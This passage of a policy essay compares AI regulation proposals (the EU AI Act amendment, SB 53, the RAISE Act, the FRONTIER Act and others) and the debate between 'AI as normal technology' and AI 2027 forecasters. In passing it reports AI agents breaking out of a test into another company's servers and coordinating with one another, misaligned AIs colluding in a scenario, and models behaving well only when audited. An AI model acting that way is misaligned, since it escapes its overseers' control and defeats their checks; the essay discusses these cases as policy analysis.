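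It is also unclear how many companies will have to pay. The Commission assumed in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute used a language model and human reviewers to classify German AI startups, and 142 of the 559 it could classify, or 25%, came out as high-risk. But it counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its products was. If each of those startups had only one high-risk use of AI, those uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 in the full sample of 628 startups, which is within the Commission's range. The Commission may have been right about applications and still have underestimated the burden on startups, since a startup with even one high-risk product has to meet the duties. High-risk startups have raised about as much money as others, so investors don't seem worried so far, though they may not have priced the duties in yet.

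Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer can't control what people do with it or foresee every use. A rule that makes developers responsible for all uses may therefore end open release. The AI Futures Project replies that most proposed safety laws exempt open-source projects, and that company models will become dangerous long before open ones do. It adds that rules for the big companies would help open developers compete. But Narayanan and Kapoor now say that open models are only months behind. If so, a law that covered only company models would leave a similar danger unregulated within a year.

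Restrictions can also hurt defenders. If developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, the people who repair software lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker can train a model without the restriction. This is a serious drawback of limiting what models will do, but it doesn't apply to rules that make companies report incidents or publish test results.

### The Collingridge dilemma

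In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, customers and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who oppose early AI rules tend to cite the lack of knowledge at the start, and people who want them tend to cite the difficulty of changing things later. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which would keep much of the benefit of waiting for more information.

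Laws can become entrenched too. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule have a reason to defend it, particularly if it keeps out competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that rules will freeze products and ways of working before anyone knows which are best. For instance, if a law treats every decision as either fully automated or not, a company that invents a good form of partial oversight gains nothing by using it.

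The EU changed its law faster than this worry would suggest. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) notes that legislators reached a deal within about five months. The amendment was in force eight months after the proposal. However, postponing a duty that hasn't begun is easier than repealing one that companies have spent years meeting, and the amendment kept the Act's basic categories.

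The postponement also lets the technology become entrenched. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly (systems for public authorities have their own rule). A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a competitor launched a month later would have to comply. The 16 extra months for stand-alone systems will increase the number of exempt products, and no later vote is needed to keep them exempt.

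The same amendment banned apps that make nude images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, after eight that took effect in February 2025. Legislators had not thought to include it the first time. They corrected the omission within months of the proposal, but that did not help the people such apps had already humiliated.

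### What makes a measure extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection is that a state shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think this explains much of the opposition to the California bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the state was exceeding its authority, because its reasons persuaded only people who already accepted the bill's premises.

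The AI Futures Project asks in reply whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concern about AI that entrenches discrimination passes the same test. It probably doesn't, since people disagree about what counts as discrimination and how far the state should go to prevent it. The test is too strict if one reasonable objector can defeat a rule. A weaker version, which requires better evidence for more restrictive measures, avoids this problem.

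That is close to the position Kapoor and Narayanan take in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, not harm that has happened or that someone has demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative would work.
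- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what an AI company may release because criminals might misuse it.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, and each mark it has raises the standard of justification. An incident-reporting law that a legislature passes after the break-ins of summer 2026 is quite ordinary by this test. A presidential order that bans the release of a model before anyone has misused it has all three marks.

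The second mark fits misuse better than accidents. The essay appeared before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it mostly addresses criminals who use somebody else's tool. That case involved no criminal, and the developer running the test was most directly responsible. A rule requiring developers to contain such tests therefore has none of the three marks, even though it restricts an AI company.

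### Why nonproliferation might fail

Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation, which limits who may build, release or use capable models, would be burdensome and ineffective. They compare it with controlling nuclear weapons, which has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those controls have worked as well as they have because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no similar bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public, rival states can catch up with the best models within months, and training keeps getting cheaper.

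A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding controls. It might begin by restricting chip exports, then license new models, ban open ones, and eventually restrict where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They call the policy brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If somebody steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it would have few other defences.

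They don't reject every measure of this kind. They consider chip export controls modest and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

The most advanced AI models do have a physical bottleneck, and the claim that AI has none is too strong. Leicht points out that these models need huge amounts of computing power and electricity and are hard to hide, so a capable state can strongly influence who builds them. That influence fades as each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, so limits on access are more likely to delay its spread than to prevent it.

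Even a delay of a few months may help, because defenders can use it to look for flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Suppose a software company needs one month to repair a flaw and a hospital needs four more to install the update. The delay protects the hospital only if it lasts at least five months. It also helps only if people use it to make repairs, so in this case limiting access and spending on defence depend on each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they object to relying on it.

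### Encryption and automated bug-finding

The May essay uses history to show that governments have overreacted to new technology before. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a danger because it would let criminals communicate in secret. The government restricted exports, proposed that every product include a way for officials to read messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime.

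The other precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, tools called fuzzers have found software flaws by feeding a program vast numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. They find flaws far better than any unaided person can, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more, partly because they have fuller access to their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted to one kind of superhuman bug-finder without extraordinary measures.

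Neither case closely matches an AI agent. Encryption mainly protects its users, so restricting it weakened security directly. A fuzzer reports a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the flaw can be exploited and build the attack. In its simulated network takeovers, Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work that a fuzzer leaves to the attacker. The history is still a good reason to distrust an official who says a dual-use tool must be kept from the public, but it is weaker evidence that defenders will gain more than attackers this time.

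As an example on the other side, the essay cites Americans' acceptance of more FBI surveillance after the invention of dynamite led to a wave of terrorism. So extraordinary powers have sometimes lasted, though that doesn't show they were necessary.

### Resilience as the alternative

In the early days of the internet, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their products automatically, and improving their browsers, operating systems and security updates. Governments didn't limit who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan want a similar response to AI. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, and reward experts who find flaws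 there. They would also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

So they object to particular measures, not to acting early. The 2025 essay already recommended early-warning systems, incident reporting, transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. They were more cautious about releasing open models and dividing oversight among many regulators, which they thought would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They thought governments should be ready to reverse those two policies. RAND likewise gives more weight to how people deploy AI than to how companies develop it, and thinks firms and local governments can build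 resilience too, not just national governments.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to put into practice. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all three. By contrast, a president can restrict a company with one signature. By May 2026 Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. Well-run resilience may well be better than badly run nonproliferation, but a government has to compare the version of each that it could deliver.

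Another advantage of resilience, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that it puts no costs on AI companies. But somebody still has to pay, and if hospitals or taxpayers do, the public is covering a risk that the companies helped to create. Ohm thinks Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience too much and would rather target the concentration of power in a few companies. Ali accepts that AI is normal, but his *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* supports regulating now, using old tools to address that concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud-computing market, and he compares them to the railways, which once carried 90% of America's coal and whose prices states and Congress eventually regulated.

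### When the defenders' AI is the problem

The AI Futures Project mainly replies that resilience depends on defenders being able to trust their own tools. If both the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are misaligned, giving defenders better AI doesn't help. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the US and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal instead. The group concedes in a footnote that defence might be possible if only some AIs are misaligned, but it fears that without a concerted effort all of them will be misaligned.

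Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice bad behaviour earlier, because an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. In reply, the AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update that, the group says, nobody had tested. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards. This is good evidence that companies are not always cautious, but a chatbot that gives offensive answers is a long way from one that controls a power grid.

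The break-ins of summer 2026 offer evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents passed orders to one another and followed them, so misbehaving agents have now cooperated in practice. But Hugging Face detected and contained them, partly with open AI models. Resilience worked against agents that made mistakes and left traces. Against systems much more capable than the defenders, it would depend on at least some equally capable AI being trustworthy, and nobody has shown that yet.

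The group also questions whether spreading AI widely makes governments better at responding to surprises. It compares the problem to cutting off a terrorist group's money, which is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a few large banks also make obvious targets, and that relying on them works only while they remain secure.

One can support resilience without sharing their view of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, argues that slow adoption is due to institutions and is weak evidence about the technology itself. Yet it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if AI is unlike anything before it.

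### Slow for the economy, fast for attackers

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology view of AI's economic effects but not of its safety. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that the view fits the economic evidence well: more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his safety argument, AI is abnormal because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't expect, including in hacking and biology, and this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They add that he doesn't say which rules he has in mind.

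His combination of views is coherent, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree. The slow diffusion that delays AI's effects on jobs doesn't hold back attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital under attack may take months to approve a new security tool. Slow diffusion can even make misuse worse if it delays defenders more than attackers. A government could therefore reasonably wait for more evidence on jobs while acting quickly on security.

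### Has waiting ever been costly?

The AI Futures Project gives examples of regretted delay, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, but does not estimate how much harm the delay caused. One example also involves a regret about too much caution, because the group wishes that earlier generations had built more nuclear power, or at least had not sabotaged existing plants. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite nuclear power as a technology generally thought to have been held back by a public backlash over safety.

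Narayanan and Kapoor give better examples in their own history. They say that regulators were slow to act on social media, but researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms do, so nobody knows how much the delay mattered. In the early decades of the car, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Thompson, summarising their view, notes that meatpacking and coal mining also went through a period of chaos before regulation caught up. Such delays may have been normal, but miners and drivers died because of them.

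The internet worms are the closest parallel to AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action to improve cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the worms' damage. Governments wouldn't have needed to predict any particular worm, because faster security updates and better-tested operating systems would have helped against nearly all of them.

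## Which measures make sense whenever AGI arrives?

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes robust investments as those that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives and whatever approach produces it, including one nobody uses today. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination, none of which depends on a particular kind of technology.

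RAND's examples of policies that depend on AGI timelines are aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it isn't.

### When to act in each field

RAND also thinks that policies in different fields should respond to different evidence, and that security measures should follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, so governments need to test models before release. For security, RAND would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

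Support for innovation should run continuously, because research programmes, training and computing infrastructure take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them wastes money. Economic adjustment payments should wait for observed effects, such as lost jobs or changes in pay, but the programmes themselves must be prepared earlier because they take years to set up. RAND adds that even this approach assumes gradual disruption. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

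The same researchers want governments to reassess their plans when AI reaches concrete milestones, such as completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making these milestones "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, partly because AI had already passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy.

That description was fair in early 2026 but soon became outdated. RAND's list of indicators still described models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously" in fields such as cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. By the end of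 June, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI security, and the government had imposed and lifted export controls on two models. A demonstration can evidently prompt a government to act without a trip wire, though this government acted in a hurry and with whatever powers it had.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, prefers automatic triggers. Public bodies would decide in advance which capabilities or patterns of incidents automatically lead to tighter access or an independent review. This is compatible with RAND's caution as long as the automatic step is mild. A review triggered by a faulty benchmark wastes a few weeks, but a shutdown could cut off a service that people rely on.

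RAND's main caveat is that many of these preparations may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect. RAND sees this as a reason to start immediately and put quick measures first. The caveat also makes "robust" slightly too strong a word for a slow project such as a new testing body, which might be able to do little more than test models for hacking ability if human-level AI arrives that soon.

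### A joint statement by two opposing camps

Some of the best-known opponents in the timelines debate have agreed on much the same list. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor, three of the *AI 2027* forecasters (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) and Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where three of the six spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

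They agree that the law should require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They also want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry and help evaluate models, and to watch for a company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret. They say nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, in which they include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

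The statement doesn't mention licensing, a pause, chip controls or safety nets for workers. The two camps could agree on so much partly because they left out the measures that depend most on a forecast.

Several of their shared forecasts have held up poorly. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems made original discoveries in mathematics in 2026. They thought AI would mostly be a tool, unable to operate alone for long, unless it was "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can. In July 2026, eight days passed before OpenAI investigated what its agents were doing on another company's servers. The forecasters also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their medians were then 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Lifland and his colleagues now expect AI researchers better than any human in 2027.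 The forecasters also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still failed at booking a flight in late 2029, but it's too early to judge that forecast.

The shared policies mostly still make sense, because they never relied on progress being slow. Disclosure matters more if companies are automating their own research. The advice to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned looks better since the break-ins of 2026. The claim that wider use of AI is generally good is a little weaker, since it applies better to tools than to agents that attack third parties.

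The agreement on controlling AI is less stable. Both camps want safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned, but the *AI 2027* forecasters expect such safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. For them, this part of the agreement was always temporary, and they now think it will end soon. Their group therefore also wants an industry-wide pause, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

### Eight measures compared

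The three arguments offer a rough way to sort measures. A measure is timeline-robust if Argument B, from present problems, is enough to justify it, because B's premises don't involve AGI. The exception is a measure that would make an early AGI more dangerous. Argument C, from uncertainty, adds most to the case for things that take years to build. A measure that only Argument A supports is timeline-contingent. The table sorts eight proposals this way.

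| Measure | A: AGI is near | B: present problems | C: nobody knows | It would be a mistake if... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, as early warning | Yes | Yes | the definition left out tests and failed attempts |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | auditors only checked that a company follows its own weak rules |
| Government testing capacity | Only if ready in time | Yes, for hacking ability | Yes, strongly | developers refused access, or models behaved well only when tested |
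| Agent identification | Barely | Yes | Barely | it burdened honest firms while attackers ignored it |
| Safety nets | Yes, on a large scale | Only help for young people entering work | Yes, for the machinery | they were built for the wrong workers |
| Licensing before release | Yes | For models with proven dangerous abilities | Partly | the danger arose inside the company before release |
| Halt to training | Yes, if AGI would also be very dangerous | No | Only if the chance of catastrophe is high | AGI were decades away, or rivals kept training |
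| Chip controls | Yes, to buy time | Weakly | Partly, as governments can lift them | they pushed a rival into building better chips of its own |

The measures in the first four rows make sense whenever AGI arrives. The case for a halt depends on when it arrives. Safety nets fall in between, because the systems for delivering payments are useful at any date, but the case for large payments depends on how fast people lose their jobs. Licensing is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the licence covers every new model or only those shown to be capable of serious damage.

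Audits and government testing overlap, so a legislature has to decide how much of each it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's proposals for private assessors, points out that there are only about five leading AI companies, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

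Chip controls seem to depend on timelines because their main effect is to delay a rival country. A four-year delay might decide who builds AGI first if it is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, the rival has plenty of time to build the chip industry that the controls gave it a reason to want. But much of the support for chip controls has little to do with AGI. A government that wants to keep advanced chips out of a rival's military can defend them without any view on timelines. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push in November for stricter controls in the annual defence bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that Congress may act before the new members arrive in January.

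### What American laws and bills contain

The state laws passed so far fall near the top of the table. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risk, to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

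New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the legislature then brought it into line with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version gives companies 72 hours to report an incident but omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party audits to the same transparency rules.

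Congress has passed nothing comparable, but members and companies have proposed a good deal more.

| Federal proposal | Main requirement | Who could stop a model | Reason behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports | Commerce Secretary | Rapid progress in AI |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, public reports, outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Dangerous uses of the strongest models |
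| AI Kill Switch Act | A working shutdown mechanism, incident reports | Homeland Security Department | The Hugging Face break-in |
| American AI Security Act | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | Release generally depends on following NSA advice | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department testing before release | Energy Department | AI nearing human level in most fields |

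These laws and bills identify the models they cover by things such as computing power, training cost or the company's revenue, so none of them depends on AGI's arrival to take effect. Officials can measure these things more easily than they can determine whether AGI has arrived.

Their reasons vary more than their requirements do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes Argument C in its findings, which say that reporting lets the government monitor effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no findings. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says that AI is advancing rapidly and that regulation has to keep pace without undermining innovation, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

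Only the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to Argument A. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's rationale is that the US needs secure testing as AI approaches human-level performance "in virtually all domains". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, reports that officials would also have to assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, potentially including nationalisation. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

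Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would also come close to a licence, but it relies on particular dangerous abilities instead of human-level AI. It is also easier on developers, because the NSA would have only 30 days for a review, extendable once by 30 more, and a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Even so, it goes well beyond the executive order of June 2026, which sets up voluntary access for the government and rules out mandatory licensing. A near-licence therefore doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, but the government would need testers who can finish on time.

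People's motives for supporting a law can differ from the reasons in its text. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it cited the speed of progress as one reason, saying that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the senators negotiating a bipartisan safety bill were largely motivated by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. People with such fears can support the same reporting law as people who only want fewer break-ins, much as Stix and Maas hoped.

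### The forecasts these bills still need

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a forecast of AGI, but it does require another difficult estimate. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose the benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has good probabilities for AI catastrophe applies here, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree by more than two percentage points.

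The emergency powers have a similar problem. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same figures, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents leading labs have disclosed did not cause harm on that scale. An official who wanted to use the powers before the first such disaster would therefore have to predict that it was coming.

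The bills differ in how hard they make it to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after June's export controls. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

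The FRONTIER Act's deadlines illustrate RAND's caveat. If Congress passed the act on 1 February 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due by the end of July, and the first safety plans and audits by February 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI better than the best human researchers will probably exist before then. Someone who accepts that forecast has more reason to enforce SB 53, which is already in effect, than to perfect a federal audit system.

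### Is the agreement cheap?

A sceptic could say that everyone accepts these measures because they change so little, and there is some evidence for this. Transformer describes SB 315 as "not a particularly burdensome bill" and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. The accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

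The penalties are also modest. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that broke a reporting rule for 90 days could owe up to $90 million, which is less than 2% of three years' revenue for a developer in the top tier.

But agreement among experts and companies has been easier to get than votes in Congress. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, now hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Congress would probably have passed some of these measures by now if they required nothing of anyone.

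A mild law can also require companies to keep publishing their incidents when one is embarrassing, which is when outsiders most need to hear about it. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop at that point. The information is also valuable to people who want much stricter rules, because nobody can make a good case for or against licensing without knowing how often models get out of control.

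Agreeing on mild measures does harm if they replace stronger ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors were targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought an earlier version, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

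The sponsors may be reconsidering this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan published on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. The bill's text had not yet changed.

### Rules sized for today's agents

A law can also give false comfort by appearing to cover a danger that it misses. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. But the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system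 in the previous year, which, read literally, would exempt a new model.

The distinction between released and unreleased models matters even more for AGI. The danger in Argument A begins with a company's own automated research, so a review before release would come too late. The FRONTIER Act does better because it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and let the Commerce Secretary restrict that use. Anyone who takes short timelines seriously should care more about this clause than about most of the rest of the bill.

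The bill's threshold is a weaker point. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the official in charge could raise that number but not lower it. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years it would take 0.75 × 10²⁶, so a new developer could build a model with the same ability outside the law, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

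The official would review the threshold at least every two years. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. Xavier suggests reviewing governance arrangements every three or six months. At the same rate, task length would grow about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. Quarterly reviews would exhaust a small agency, but an annual review that could raise or lower the threshold seems manageable.

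Even with these gaps, a reporting law is better than none, since officials without incident reports would understand stronger systems even less. Most of the gaps are drafting errors that a legislature could correct by extending the law to accidents during tests and to models that companies use only internally.

Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the most powerful models do what they do. Better drafting won't solve this problem. An auditor who can't tell whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because it has noticed the audit can still sign a clean report. The law should at least make auditors state how much of the model's behaviour they could explain.
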